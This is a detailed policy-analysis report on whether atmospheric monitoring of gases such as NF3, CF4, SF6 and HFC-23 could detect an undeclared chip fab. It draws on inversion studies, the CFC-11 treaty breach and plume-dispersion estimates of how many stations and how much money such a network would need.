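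Arnold and colleagues could infer very little about China's NF3 emissions. Their 2015 estimate was 0.36 ± 1.36 Gg. The uncertainty was this large because the gas travels farther to Gosan and arrives more diluted, and because they had deliberately given their prior very little weight.

North Korea is a closer parallel to a hidden fab, since it is a closed country near the best-placed station in the region. In the inventories that Guo and Fang compared, its NF3 emissions are zero. The estimate from Gosan for 2015 was 0.15 ± 0.16 Gg, which is consistent with zero but also with the emissions of a dozen large fabs with no abatement.

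Comparing a regional estimate with the world total can expose some errors. Arnold and colleagues' estimate of China's CF4 emissions jumped from about 4 Gg in 2011 to 8.25 Gg in 2012. That would have been 74% of the world's emissions, and the background showed no matching jump, so they concluded that the result was very likely spurious. Most probably, the inversion had placed some emissions too far from the station. This inflates the total because a more distant source must emit more to produce the same reading. In the invented example, a reading of 1 ppt at station 1 takes 0.25 Gg from region A but 1 Gg from region B. Arnold and colleagues thought that two stations on either side of the area would do much better.

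### How much comes from the prior?

Arnold and colleagues tested how much their CF4 inversion depended on the prior, its starting estimate of emissions. They spread each country's inventory emissions evenly over its land to form the prior, then repeated the inversion with different uncertainties on it. When they allowed an error of 10 times the prior value in each grid cell, the prior still noticeably lowered the results. At 100 times or more, raising the allowed error further hardly changed the results, so the measurements were determining them. For most years, they estimated China's emissions at more than twice the inventory figure.

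An and colleagues had less data for their study of SF6. After filtering and averaging, they had 4,885 measurements over 11 years, or about 440 a year, to estimate emissions from 150 areas. Their prior came from EDGAR, a European Commission inventory in which China's emissions rise over time. With this prior, China's estimated emissions averaged 1.91 Gg a year more in 2019–2021 than in 2011–2013. With a constant prior of 4 Gg, the increase was only 1.15 Gg. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on the prior, but both figures exceed the world increase of 1.04 Gg, so the study's main conclusion, that China more than accounted for the world's growth, holds with either prior.

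### Which industry is responsible?

The inversion gives a map of emissions but does not identify the factories, so An and colleagues compared the map with what they knew about each region's industry. For CF4, the largest source was usually north-western China, which has few people but produces a great deal of aluminium. Their prior distributed emissions by the brightness of lights at night, which put most of them in the crowded east. The finding is more convincing because the measurements shifted the estimate west, against the prior.

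They also used the ratio of C2F6 to CF4. It is generally below 0.1 for aluminium smelters and above 0.4 for chip and display factories. In the north-west and south-west it was close to 0.1, which suggests smelters. In the east it averaged 0.28. If smelters there had a ratio of exactly 0.1 and electronics factories 0.4, the electronics share of CF4 would be

(0.28 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1) = 60%

With ratios of 0.05 and 0.6, it would be about 42%. Either result fits An and colleagues' conclusion that the two industries contribute comparable amounts in the east.

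This test may fail for the fabs that matter most to an agreement on AI chips. Those fabs no longer clean with C2F6, so their ratio could be low enough to resemble a smelter's more than an older fab's.

Some of the largest C2F6 emissions were around the Yangtze delta, which has many chip and display factories. The chip factory locations came from a Wikipedia list, which is good enough for explaining a region's emissions but would not include an undeclared fab.

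For SF6, the provincial estimates correlated strongly with electricity generation and use (0.83) but not with magnesium production (0.11). An and colleagues concluded that the power industry was probably the main source. The estimates correlated even more strongly with night lights (0.86), but this match may be partly circular because An and colleagues had also used night lights to distribute the SF6 prior.

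With a station nearby, Arnold and colleagues could locate NF3 emissions on South Korea's south-east coast, around Ulsan, where a plant makes the gas. If the plant is far enough from the factories that use NF3, its leaks could be a significant source.

### The right total from the wrong source

In a newer study, *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues (2025) used a much denser network of 22 European stations, eight of them in Germany. They estimated that Germany's SF6 emissions fell from 112 ± 26 tonnes in 2020 to 89 ± 15 tonnes in 2023 (uncertainties are two standard deviations). Germany's inventory gave 132 tonnes for 2020, which is within the uncertainty of that year's estimate.

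But the inventory appears to misidentify the main source. It attributed 68 to 82% of the emissions to the disposal of old soundproof windows filled with SF6. Emissions from window disposal should appear around every large city, but the measurements indicate that 37% of the national total came from one area of the south-west, about 130 kilometres on each side. That area contains the only factory in Europe that makes and recycles SF6. Meixner and colleagues concluded that the inventory overestimates emissions from windows and underestimates those from industry.

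Meixner and colleagues compared their results with an independent inversion that used a different wind model, a different prior and only three German stations. For 2020 the two national totals were close, at 112 and 119 tonnes, but the estimates for the area in the south-west were 59 ± 16 and 28 ± 9 tonnes. As in the invented example, the total was fairly stable while its division between places was unstable. The two south-western areas also differed slightly, and the independent inversion lacked the two stations that most often recorded the pollution. When Meixner and colleagues left out all the German stations, their inversion still found the source, but less precisely.

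Even with the dense network, the model missed much of the detail. At the Taunus Observatory, near Frankfurt, 18% of the readings counted as pollution events. The model reproduced 11% of these events before the inversion and 45% after it. It missed the rest partly because the inversion used three-month average emissions, which smooth out short bursts.

### Gaps in the inventories and in the network

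An agreement on chips would have to compare emissions estimated from air measurements with those that states declare. For most of these gases, the two already differ widely, even without hidden fabs. According to Guo and Fang, atmospheric measurements implied that emissions of SF6, NF3 and PFCs in 2020 were equivalent to 424 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. EDGAR accounted for 268 million, the EPA for 167 million and countries' reports to the UN climate convention for only 25 million.

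Much of the last gap comes from missing reports, because developing countries do not have to report these gases every year. Other gaps arise because inventories cover different sources. For example, the EPA's estimate of China's SF6 emissions leaves out those from making electrical equipment. The EPA estimated 1.6 Gg for 2018, while China reported 3 Gg and several other studies found 4 to 5 Gg. China's official figures covered only about 34 to 41% of the CF4 emissions and 23 to 28% of the C2F6 emissions that An and colleagues estimated from air measurements.

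Better emissions accounting can close some of these gaps. China's reported SF6 emissions moved much closer to the top-down estimates from 2014 onwards, and a 2023 inventory of its CF4 emissions was only about 6% below the top-down figure for 2019. However, regular reporting does not guarantee accuracy. Japan reports its NF3 emissions every year, but Liu and colleagues' top-down and bottom-up estimates were both higher than the reported figures. An unexplained excess of NF3 is weak evidence of an unlawful factory until inspectors can explain the emissions from lawful ones.

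Many places have no top-down estimate to compare with the reports. Guo and Fang list southern, western and central Asia, all of South America and most of Africa among the regions that the main networks do not cover. AGAGE has two stations in California, but the prevailing wind there comes from the Pacific, so they record only part of what the United States emits. India, Russia and parts of China have too few stations to quantify emissions of HFC-23 (the etching gas CHF3), according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*.

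Many AGAGE stations are in remote places, which makes them well suited to measuring background levels. Choi, Western and colleagues (2026) found that most of them recorded only background levels of halon-2402, an ozone-depleting gas, or occasional small rises. They used data from the Gosan station to estimate East Asia's emissions.

Emissions estimates that rely on Gosan are highly uncertain even for eastern China. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* combined four inversion methods to estimate emissions of another ozone-depleting gas. Its estimate of the change in eastern China's emissions between 2017 and 2020 ranged from a fall of 2.9 Gg to a rise of 3.8 Gg. Global emissions rose by about 3 Gg, so eastern China could have accounted for all of the increase or none of it.

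Gosan also has little sensitivity to emissions from western China and eastern Japan, and it is poorly placed to detect those from Taiwan, which has one of the world's largest chip industries. Arnold and colleagues could conclude only that Taiwan probably emitted less than 0.5 Gg of CF4 a year. That limit would allow for more than 50 leading-edge fabs with typical abatement, by the earlier estimate of 9 tonnes a year for each.

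## Has air monitoring ever exposed a treaty breach or a single plant?

Air monitoring has exposed one clear breach of a treaty. Measurements showed that somebody was making CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, years after the Montreal Protocol had banned its production worldwide. The measurements narrowed the search to part of China, but journalists, campaigners and inspectors found the factories. Scientists have also measured emissions from a few individual plants, but they already knew where those plants were.

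### A banned gas reappears

Manufacturers used CFC-11 for decades to expand plastic foam for insulation. The Montreal Protocol requires countries to report all production, and according to their reports, it had stopped by the start of 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would go on leaking CFC-11, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

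The change was hard to see at first. World emissions of CFC-11 averaged 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and then rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year. By the calculation used earlier for CF4, one ppt of CFC-11 amounts to about 25,000 tonnes, so the rise would slow the decline in concentration by only half a ppt a year, in air that contained roughly 230 ppt. Shifts in atmospheric circulation can have a similar effect, and in 2016 NOAA scientists were still asking in conference talks which of the two explained the slowdown. In 2018, about five years after the rise began, they and their colleagues announced that emissions had increased and that eastern Asia was part of the cause.

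Investigators on the ground then found the source before the modellers did. In June 2018, according to *Rising CFC-11 emissions a result of commercial use in China* by the Australian trade body VASA, the New York Times reported that Chinese factories were using CFC-11 to make foam insulation. In July, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London-based non-profit, published *Blowing It* (2018), which presented evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used the gas. Executives' accounts suggested that the practice was common in the industry.

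A year later, air measurements located the source more precisely. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used the Gosan station and another on the Japanese island of Hateruma, about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the suspected source. They estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, roughly doubling its emissions. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei, two provinces that together are nearly the size of Germany. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest could have come from regions with too few stations.

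China's environment ministry announced inspections of the foam industry in August 2018, according to Reuters' *China to crack down on illegal ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Raids in Liaoning and Henan provinces that month found 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* also reports that a wider check of 1,172 companies found the gas at only 10. The raids were outside Shandong and Hebei, but this does not contradict the inversion. CFC-11 escapes from foam-blowing sites as well as from the plants that make it, and an emissions map does not separate the two.

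The Chinese government and EIA disagreed about the scale of illegal CFC-11 production. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, China's embassy in London said that investigators had checked 19 foam companies, found no CFCs at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still examining six. The embassy said they had also found two illegal producers. EIA argued that the national inspections had missed most of the trade because unregistered businesses were making the gas. Its campaigner Clare Perry later told Cooling Post, a trade publication, that China had located only three production sites, all fairly small. The treaty's technical experts had estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Hu Min, a consultant on cooling policy, told Dialogue Earth that the production was a one-off incident that showed China needed tougher environmental enforcement.

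Most of the other, unidentified producers also seem to have stopped. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the breach. This drop accounted for 60 ± 30% of the worldwide fall. NOAA says that gaps in monitoring have prevented scientists from locating the remaining emissions.

Two other gases strengthened the case that factories had been making new CFC-11, since a rise in CFC-11 alone could have come from old foam leaking faster. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually get some CFC-12 as well. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which makes sense if production stopped first and factories went on using up their stocks. The emissions showed only part of what the factories had made, because much of the CFC-11 remains in the foam.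 NOAA estimates the extra CFC-11 stored in eastern China's products by 2019 at 75,000 tonnes, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000.

### HFC-23 and the missing destruction

About 95% of HFC-23, the etching gas CHF3, forms as an unwanted by-product in plants that make HCFC-22. Without controls, these plants produce 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. They can burn the waste gas, and China reported destroying 45% of it in 2015 and 99.8% in 2018. India ordered its producers to destroy all of theirs from 2016. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that the two countries' measures should have cut world emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose.

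The mismatch is hard to blame on the method, because reports and measurements had agreed well for about 20 years. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) puts the average difference from 1995 to 2014 at only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year. For part of that time, a UN scheme paid plants in developing countries to destroy the gas and verified the amounts. The gap opened in 2015, when countries began reporting steep increases in destruction.

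World emissions peaked in 2018–2019 and were still 14,200 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, at least 11,400 tonnes more than the reports implied. Eastern China alone emitted 5,600 ± 700 tonnes that year, while China reported emitting 900 tonnes nationwide and generating about 19,200 tonnes of the by-product. If the HCFC-22 plants were the source, they can't have destroyed more than about 71% of it, even if the rest of China emitted nothing. The estimates for eastern China don't depend entirely on Gosan, since measurements at Guangzhou gave a consistent but much less precise figure of 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year for 2021–2022.

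North Korea, by contrast, declared 8 tonnes for 2023, which matched the estimate of 10 ± 10 tonnes from measurements at Gosan. This is weaker support than it looks, because such a small uncertainty can come partly from the inversion's small starting estimate.

The regional estimates add up to only 6,100 ± 700 tonnes, or 43% of the world total. There are no recent measurement-based estimates for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, which also make HCFC-22, but these five countries accounted for only about 7% of the HFC-23 that countries reported generating, or 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had destroyed none of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would still have no known origin. Some of that probably comes from parts of China and Japan that Gosan is not sensitive to. The rest would have to come from unreported production or unidentified sources.

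Chemists have looked for other sources of HFC-23. Montzka and colleagues cite an estimate that all known industrial sources, including chip factories, emit 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year after subtracting reported destruction. Reactions between other gases in the atmosphere add less than 220 tonnes. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* concluded that countries had probably destroyed less than they reported, but did not rule out that some other process emits far more than currently estimated. Montzka and colleagues were more cautious and said the atmospheric data don't show why the emissions continue.

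The treaty's institutions have not treated this as a breach. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, has required countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". Megumi Seki, who heads the treaty's secretariat, told Inside Climate News that nobody had defined the phrase. The secretariat accepts that a country has complied if it reports destroying some of the gas at each plant. It accepts the figures as reported, and it had no cases under investigation. Projects supported by the treaty's fund use a stricter standard, under which a plant's HFC-23 emissions may not exceed 0.1% of the HCFC-22 it makes. Applied to the world's reported production in 2023, that limit would allow about 1,200 tonnes of emissions, roughly a twelfth of the amount that reached the atmosphere.

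At the members' meeting in 2024, the United States and Canada asked countries with large discrepancies to reduce them. China replied that the problem needed more research and technical capacity. The members agreed to share monitoring data voluntarily, invited HCFC-22 producers to explain how they calculate emissions, and asked their scientists for another report. In January 2024 China had drafted a rule requiring plants to destroy 99.99% of the gas, but more than a year later it had not brought it into force.

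The CFC-11 evidence was less precise in some ways, but it led to raids within months because all new production was banned, so inspectors who found a drum of CFC-11 had found a violation. An inspector at an HCFC-22 plant would have to show that the plant was burning too little of a gas it was allowed to make.

### Measuring one plant

About two dozen Chinese factories are widely thought to produce most of the world's HFC-23. The regional estimate doesn't show which of them release it, and finding out requires measurements taken much closer to the factories.

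Rust, Vollmer and colleagues, in *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions*, did this at a Dutch factory that makes fluoropolymers such as Teflon. In the summer of 2022 they released a harmless tracer gas, HFC-161, right beside the plant. A Medusa instrument sampled air from near the top of a tall mast at Cabauw, 22 kilometres away. HFC-161 is almost absent from ordinary air, so any that reached the mast came from the release. The wind should dilute both gases equally, and the factory's emission follows from a simple ratio:

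HFC-23 emission = tracer release × (extra HFC-23 / extra tracer) × (70 / 48)

The extra amounts are the rises above background at the mast, in ppt, and 70 and 48 are the relative molecular masses of HFC-23 and the tracer. Suppose the team releases 1 kilogram of tracer an hour, and the mast records an extra 10 ppt of tracer and 4 ppt of HFC-23. The factory would then be emitting about 0.58 kilograms of HFC-23 an hour, or 5 tonnes a year. This method avoids most of the error that comes from modelling the wind. But it assumes that the two plumes mix in the same way, and they may not, because the tracer was released 10 metres above the ground and a factory's gases may come from tall chimneys or leaking pipes.

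The real factory was emitting more than it had reported but still relatively little, according to *Novel measuring method for gas emissions* (2024) from Empa, the Swiss laboratory that led the work. The factory's incinerator was working. The University of Bristol's *Chemical industry failing to stop emissions of super-strong greenhouse gas HFC-23*, by three members of the team, estimates that world emissions would fall by at least 85% if every factory controlled its emissions as well. The factory cooperated, and the Dutch authorities consented.

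Tracers can work over much longer distances. Müller, Vollmer and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Regional Halocarbon Emissions*, released two of them in Seoul, once in November 2024 and once in April 2025, and detected both at Gosan, 490 kilometres to the south. They used forecasts to pick days when the wind would carry the gas there. They aimed to estimate emissions from the whole Seoul area. At that distance, the plumes from a city's many factories would have merged.

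Without a tracer, scientists can estimate a plant's emissions by sampling the air upwind and downwind and modelling how the plume spreads. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this at three fluorochemical plants in China. They estimated that the three plants emitted two to six times the total in a national inventory of 20 plants when the inventory used 2006 emission factors, but 20 to 76% of the total when it used 2019 factors. Measurements near a plant can therefore reveal a very inaccurate inventory, but the comparison depends heavily on which emission factors the inventory uses.

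The German SF6 study comes closest to finding a plant from regional measurements, because the polluted area it mapped contains Europe's only SF6 factory. Meixner and colleagues estimated that the area's emissions fell from 59 tonnes in 2020 to 35 ± 13 in 2021 and 29 ± 11 in 2023. The independent inversion gave 17 ± 5 tonnes for 2021, about half as much. Some of the apparent fall after 2020 could be due to better data, because measurements from the Taunus Observatory, one of the two stations that most often recorded the pollution, began only in October 2020.

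The map was too coarse to identify a single building. In 2020 the highest-emitting square released 23.4 kilograms of SF6 per square kilometre. The squares were about 25 kilometres across, so that was roughly 15 tonnes, a quarter of the area's total. If a single factory emitted nearly all of the area's total, the inversion attributed most of its emissions to neighbouring squares. Meixner and colleagues acknowledge that the area may contain several sources, and they did not report measurements at the factory.

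Earlier studies had also found a large source in southern Germany, going back to at least 2017. It took years and a much denser monitoring network to connect it to a factory, even though the factory had never been secret.

### Why these sources were detectable

| Case | Size of the source | Time taken | Precision of location | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, eastern China | About 7,000 extra tonnes a year | Slowdown by 2013, announced in 2018, traced in 2019 | Around two provinces | Factory investigations, seizures, later fall |
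| HFC-23, eastern China | 4,700 tonnes more in 2023 than all China reported | Gap opened in 2015, rise published by 2020 | Eastern part of the country | A second station, but no published check of the plants |
| SF6, south-western Germany | 29 to 59 tonnes a year | Source known by 2017, linked to a factory in 2025 | About 130 by 130 kilometres | A known factory in the area, and a second inversion |
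| HFC-23, Dutch factory | Low, but above the factory's own figure | Seven weeks of tracer tests | Already known | A measured release of tracer |

Scientists knew in each case what kind of source to look for. If the German factory had been secret, the map would still have shown high emissions in the south-west, but scientists would have had no known factory to match them to. The official inventory already had a plausible explanation for the national total, which was old windows. A mistaken inventory can conceal a secret source as long as the total looks right.

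The sources were also either very large or close to the instruments. The German source was by far the smallest that a regional network identified, yet it emitted 29 tonnes in 2023, about three times the CF4 that the hypothetical chip fab would emit with typical abatement. Germany had eight stations in that study, while the estimates of eastern China's CFC-11 emissions came from two stations in other countries.

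Long records mattered as much as the number of stations. Without measurements from before 2012, nobody could have shown that CFC-11 was falling too slowly, and 20 years of agreement made the later HFC-23 gap much more convincing. A network set up after a state had started to cheat would lack that history. The existing network depends on a few governments for money. NASA's Earth science division helps fund five of AGAGE's 16 stations, and in 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to halve the division's budget, as Inside Climate News reported.

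## Could a monitoring network find one undeclared chip fab?

A network could probably detect NF3 from a poorly abated fab if it had a station within about 200 kilometres downwind. Good abatement could shrink that distance to about ten kilometres. Detection depends on sensitivity, the smallest addition to the background that an instrument can reliably measure. Finding the fab also requires attribution, which means working out which source the gas came from. Even a clear detection would point to an undeclared fab only if few other factories in the area released the same gas.

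No published study seems to have calculated a detection limit for a single fab, but a textbook plume formula gives a rough estimate. The illustrative case here is a release of 5 tonnes of NF3 a year, a little less than GlobalFoundries' Singapore fab emitted in 2024. The hypothetical leading-edge fab would emit an estimated 12 tonnes a year with no abatement and 0.5 tonnes with typical abatement.

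### How much gas would reach a station?

Five tonnes a year is 0.158 grams a second. The wind carries the gas away in a widening plume. For a source near the ground, the concentration at the centre of the plume is

C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

where Q is the release rate, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. In a steady wind of 5 metres a second, under an overcast sky and over open country, standard formulas put σy at 566 metres and σz at 150 metres after 10 kilometres. So

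C = 0.158 / (π × 5 × 566 × 150) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ grams per cubic metre

A cubic metre of air contains about 42 moles of gas, and a mole of NF3 weighs 71 grams, so this is about 40 ppt.

By 100 kilometres the gas has usually mixed through the lowest layer of the atmosphere and spreads upwards much more slowly. If that layer has a depth h of 1 kilometre, the formula becomes

C = Q / (√(2π) × u × σy × h)

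The main uncertainty is the plume's sideways spread, σy. The standard formulas were fitted to distances of up to about 10 kilometres, and extending them to 100 kilometres means assuming an unrealistically steady wind. A common rule for longer distances is that σy grows by half a metre for every second of travel, which makes the plume at 100 kilometres about four times as wide as the standard formulas predict.

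| Distance | Extra NF3 in a steady wind | Extra NF3 in a shifting wind | Shifting wind, 99% abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 40 ppt | 23 ppt | 0.2 ppt |
| 100 km | 1.8 ppt | 0.4 ppt | 0.004 ppt |
| 500 km | 0.8 ppt | 0.08 ppt | 0.0008 ppt |

Engel and Meixner (2026), in *Climate Neutrality by 2050*, reported that background NF3 at the Taunus Observatory near Frankfurt rose from 3.3 ppt in February 2023 to about 4.2 ppt in mid-2025. Repeated measurements of the same gas typically varied by about 1.5%, or 0.06 ppt. If analysts require an excess of three times that, the detection threshold is about 0.2 ppt. The plume would therefore be obvious at 10 kilometres and measurable at 100, but too faint at 500 unless the wind was unusually steady.

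The estimate may be too low for the times when the signal is strongest. The SF6 source in south-western Germany emits about 30 tonnes a year, and the middle of the area where it lies is roughly 125 kilometres from the Taunus station. The same formulas predict a rise of 1 to 4.5 ppt at the station, but Engel and Meixner report occasional rises of more than 10 ppt. The gas may have been trapped in a shallow layer of air or released in a burst, or some of it may have come from another source.

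A station measures the plume only when the wind blows towards it. In a shifting wind, the part of the plume above 0.2 ppt is about 25 kilometres wide at 100 kilometres from the fab, which is 4% of a circle of that radius. If the wind blew equally often in every direction, a station taking 4,400 samples a year would catch the plume in about 170 of them. About six samples without the plume would also exceed the threshold by chance, so repeated high readings when the wind comes from one direction would be good evidence of a real source.

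CF4 can be easier to detect than NF3. With typical abatement, the hypothetical fab emits about 9 tonnes of CF4 a year but only 0.5 tonnes of NF3. At 100 kilometres in a shifting wind, the CF4 would add about 0.6 ppt. The most precise Medusas could barely detect that, since their random error for CF4 is under 0.2 ppt, but the one near Beijing, with an error of 0.4 ppt, could not reliably detect it in a single reading. The NF3 would reach only about a fifth of its detection threshold. However, CF4 is harder to attribute to a fab because aluminium smelters also emit it.

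### Why the plume disappears from the national total

A fab emitting 5 tonnes of NF3 a year would add a third of a percent to Liu and colleagues' estimate of China's emissions in 2021. The estimate has an uncertainty of 200 tonnes, which is 40 times the fab's emissions, and it would take 80 such fabs to reach twice that uncertainty. Even if each year's estimate were perfect, the fab would be hard to notice, because China's emissions grew by an average of 100 tonnes a year between 2015 and 2021.

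The plume is measurable because a station can compare the air inside it with the air just outside, using the same instrument on the same day. The fab is much harder to detect in annual averages, because at 100 kilometres it would raise the average by about 0.017 ppt, and the worldwide background rises by that much every two or three weeks.

Errors in the wind model also grow with the amount of pollution. In the German SF6 study, Engel and Meixner set the weather-related uncertainty of each reading to at least 10% of its rise above background. Even if an instrument measures a total rise of 10 ppt very precisely, the model's estimate of how much should have arrived from known sources may be wrong by 1 ppt or more, which is more than twice what the fab would add at 100 kilometres.

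The standard way of estimating regional emissions also discards some of the best evidence of a single nearby plant. An and colleagues left out SF6 samples when more than 10% of a station's sensitivity came from the 25 grid cells around it. Engel and Meixner excluded data from calm or very stable air, when a local plume can dominate the reading. Models handle such conditions badly, so these exclusions make sense for regional estimates. But a network looking for a hidden fab should keep the discarded samples and analyse them separately.

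### A fab far from other factories

If the fab were in a region with no electronics industry and 100 kilometres from a station, about 170 samples a year would contain extra NF3 that no declared local source could explain. This is the most favourable case for attribution, because the main lawful uses of NF3 are in electronics.

The Taunus record shows that a station in such a region may rarely detect NF3 pollution. The instrument can analyse up to 14 air samples a day, but in more than two years Engel and Meixner found only six with a clear excess of NF3, in three separate episodes. The excesses they report were 0.3 to 0.5 ppt. By contrast, 18% of the SF6 readings from the same station counted as pollution.

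Germany does have chip fabs, though, and the largest group is around Dresden, nearly 400 kilometres east of Taunus. Westerly winds usually carry their gases away from Taunus. The plume formula predicts that a Dresden fab releasing 5 tonnes a year would add only about 0.1 ppt at Taunus. The quiet record therefore suggests no large sources close to Taunus, but it is weak evidence about emissions around Dresden.

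Distant sources could cause false alarms. A group of factories emitting 100 tonnes of NF3 a year would add about 0.8 ppt at 1,000 kilometres, twice as much as the hidden fab adds at 100 kilometres. Several stations would help tell the two apart, because the distant plume would be hundreds of kilometres wide and should reach many of them.

Several stations would also help locate the fab. One station gives a direction but not a reliable distance, since 5 tonnes a year from 100 kilometres away looks much like 10 tonnes from 200. If two stations each found the direction to within 10 degrees, each would narrow the search to a strip about 35 kilometres wide at the fab. Two strips crossing at right angles would overlap in an area of about 1,200 square kilometres, which inspectors could search with satellite images or mobile instruments.

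With 99% abatement, the same fab would release 50 kilograms a year and add about 0.004 ppt at 100 kilometres, about a fifteenth of the random error in one reading. Averaging would reduce the error, but at this distance it would take well over ten years to collect enough samples from inside the plume, even if the background were known perfectly. The network would not detect the fab unless a station happened to be within about 10 or 20 kilometres.

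### A fab among other factories

If the undeclared fab stood beside declared fabs and display plants that together emit 100 tonnes of NF3 a year, and the gases merged into one plume, a station 100 kilometres away would measure about 8.9 ppt above background, with 8.5 ppt from the declared plants and 0.4 ppt from the hidden fab. The instrument could easily measure that total, but the wind model has an error of at least 10%, so analysts couldn't tell it from the 8.5 ppt expected from the declared plants alone.

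More measurements would not help much, because all the gas arrives from the same direction. Emissions from the hidden fab and its neighbours would affect the measurements in nearly the same way, so an inversion could estimate only their combined emissions. Analysts would then have to subtract the declared emissions, and a 5% error in those would be as large as the hidden fab's entire release.

Declared emissions are unlikely to be that accurate. Guo and Fang compared estimates for Japan, which reports its NF3 emissions every year. For 2014, inventories gave between 20 and 65 tonnes, while air measurements suggested about 750. For 2015, air measurements suggested 110 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 390 tonnes. These differences are far larger than 5 tonnes, whatever mixture of errors caused them.

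Abatement makes the hidden fab even harder to detect. Its 50 kilograms would be 0.05% of the declared plants' total, or about what they release in four and a half hours. A short equipment failure at a lawful factory could easily release more.

Stations closer to the factories would separate some of the plumes. In a shifting wind, the bulk of a plume is about 4 kilometres wide after travelling 10 kilometres and about 40 kilometres wide after travelling 100. A station 10 kilometres away could therefore distinguish two factories 8 kilometres apart if the wind blew across the line between them. But if the hidden fab were inside a declared industrial complex, even a nearby station might not separate its plume from the complex's other emissions.

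A state could make an undeclared fab harder to detect by building it next to a large lawful emitter, for example among the chip and display factories of the Yangtze delta. It could also keep total regional emissions nearly unchanged by starting the fab when a lawful plant closes or by improving abatement at other lawful plants.

A state might hide the fab's emissions even more cheaply by overstating those of its declared factories. If the declared factories emitted 100 tonnes and the hidden fab emitted 5, the state could report 105 and the air measurements would match. This would reverse the usual incentive to under-report greenhouse gases. Detecting it would require accurate measurements at each declared factory.

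### How many stations?

The earlier uranium rule gives the number of stations needed to surround every possible site with four in range. The table applies it to a country the size of Iran, using the 0.2 ppt threshold and a shifting wind. The costs come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025), which estimates that a new station for gases covered by the Montreal Protocol would cost $1.08 million to $2.44 million over five years.

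| NF3 released per year | Detection range | Stations | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | about 210 km | about 75 | $80–180 million |
| 0.5 tonnes | about 50 km | about 1,300 | $1.4–3.2 billion |
| 50 kg | about 11 km | about 27,000 | $30–67 billion |

The two shorter ranges depend on cloudy or windy weather, since strong sunshine would mix the gas upwards sooner and dilute it. The costs leave out general management and contingencies. They also assume that staff start by collecting air in flasks for two years, which is cheaper than giving the station its own instrument immediately. The network might not measure NF3 without extra work, because the Montreal Protocol doesn't cover the gas and the Medusa had to be redesigned to detect it.

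An actual network could probably use fewer stations. A fab needs a lot of electricity, water and skilled staff, so inspectors could leave out much of the desert and mountains. But with 99% abatement, even a tenth of the table's figure would be thousands of stations.

For comparison, the Montreal Protocol's members are considering ten new sampling locations worldwide. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) shows the approximate area each could sample as circles with radii of 500 and 1,000 kilometres. Mylona (2025), in *Atmospheric Monitoring of Substances Controlled under the Montreal Protocol*, says that stations should ideally be less than 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the source regions and free of local influence. These distances suit estimates of emissions from whole regions. But by the plume formula,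 a single plant would have to emit about 12 tonnes of NF3 a year to reach the detection threshold at 500 kilometres, and about 24 tonnes at 1,000.

Before choosing where to put a station, planners simulate emissions and winds to test what they could learn from a station there. Winds can change a lot during the year, so a station at one possible site in Viet Nam would sample different regions in different seasons. This helps to locate sources, but it could also leave a fab unobserved for months. A state that knew where the stations were could build a fab where its gases would usually blow out to sea or into a gap in the network.

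Researchers have published more general methods for choosing sites. *Designing optimal greenhouse gas observing networks that consider performance and cost* weighs competing objectives, because the most informative places may be inaccessible or too expensive. Matajira-Rueda, Abdallah and Lauvaux (2026), in *A novel cluster-based learning scheme to design optimal networks*, group possible sites to keep a network small while observing fossil-fuel emissions well. A search for a hidden fab would need a different objective, because good average coverage would be of little use if the state could build in the worst-covered place.

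The network would also have to be ready in time. The normal plan for a new Montreal Protocol station is to take flask samples twice a week for six months, then samples every other day for about two years, before starting to measure every two hours. Planners could shorten the wait at a good site. But the average fab takes less than two years to build, so a state that broke ground on the day planners started work on the stations could have its fab running before the stations were measuring every two hours.

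Flask sampling alone would catch relatively few plumes. If a fab 100 kilometres away released 5 tonnes a year, the twice-weekly survey might catch its plume twice in six months, and sampling every other day might catch it about eight times a year. Those detections could justify sending a better instrument.

### Short releases

These estimates assume that the fab emits at a constant rate. Suppose instead that its abatement normally destroys 99% of the gas but is off for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. During those hours the fab would emit at the full rate of 5 tonnes a year. The wind would carry the gas to a given station 100 kilometres away for about 4% of that time, so a station measuring every two hours would record one or two high readings a year. Flasks filled there every other day would capture one of these peaks about once in 12 years.

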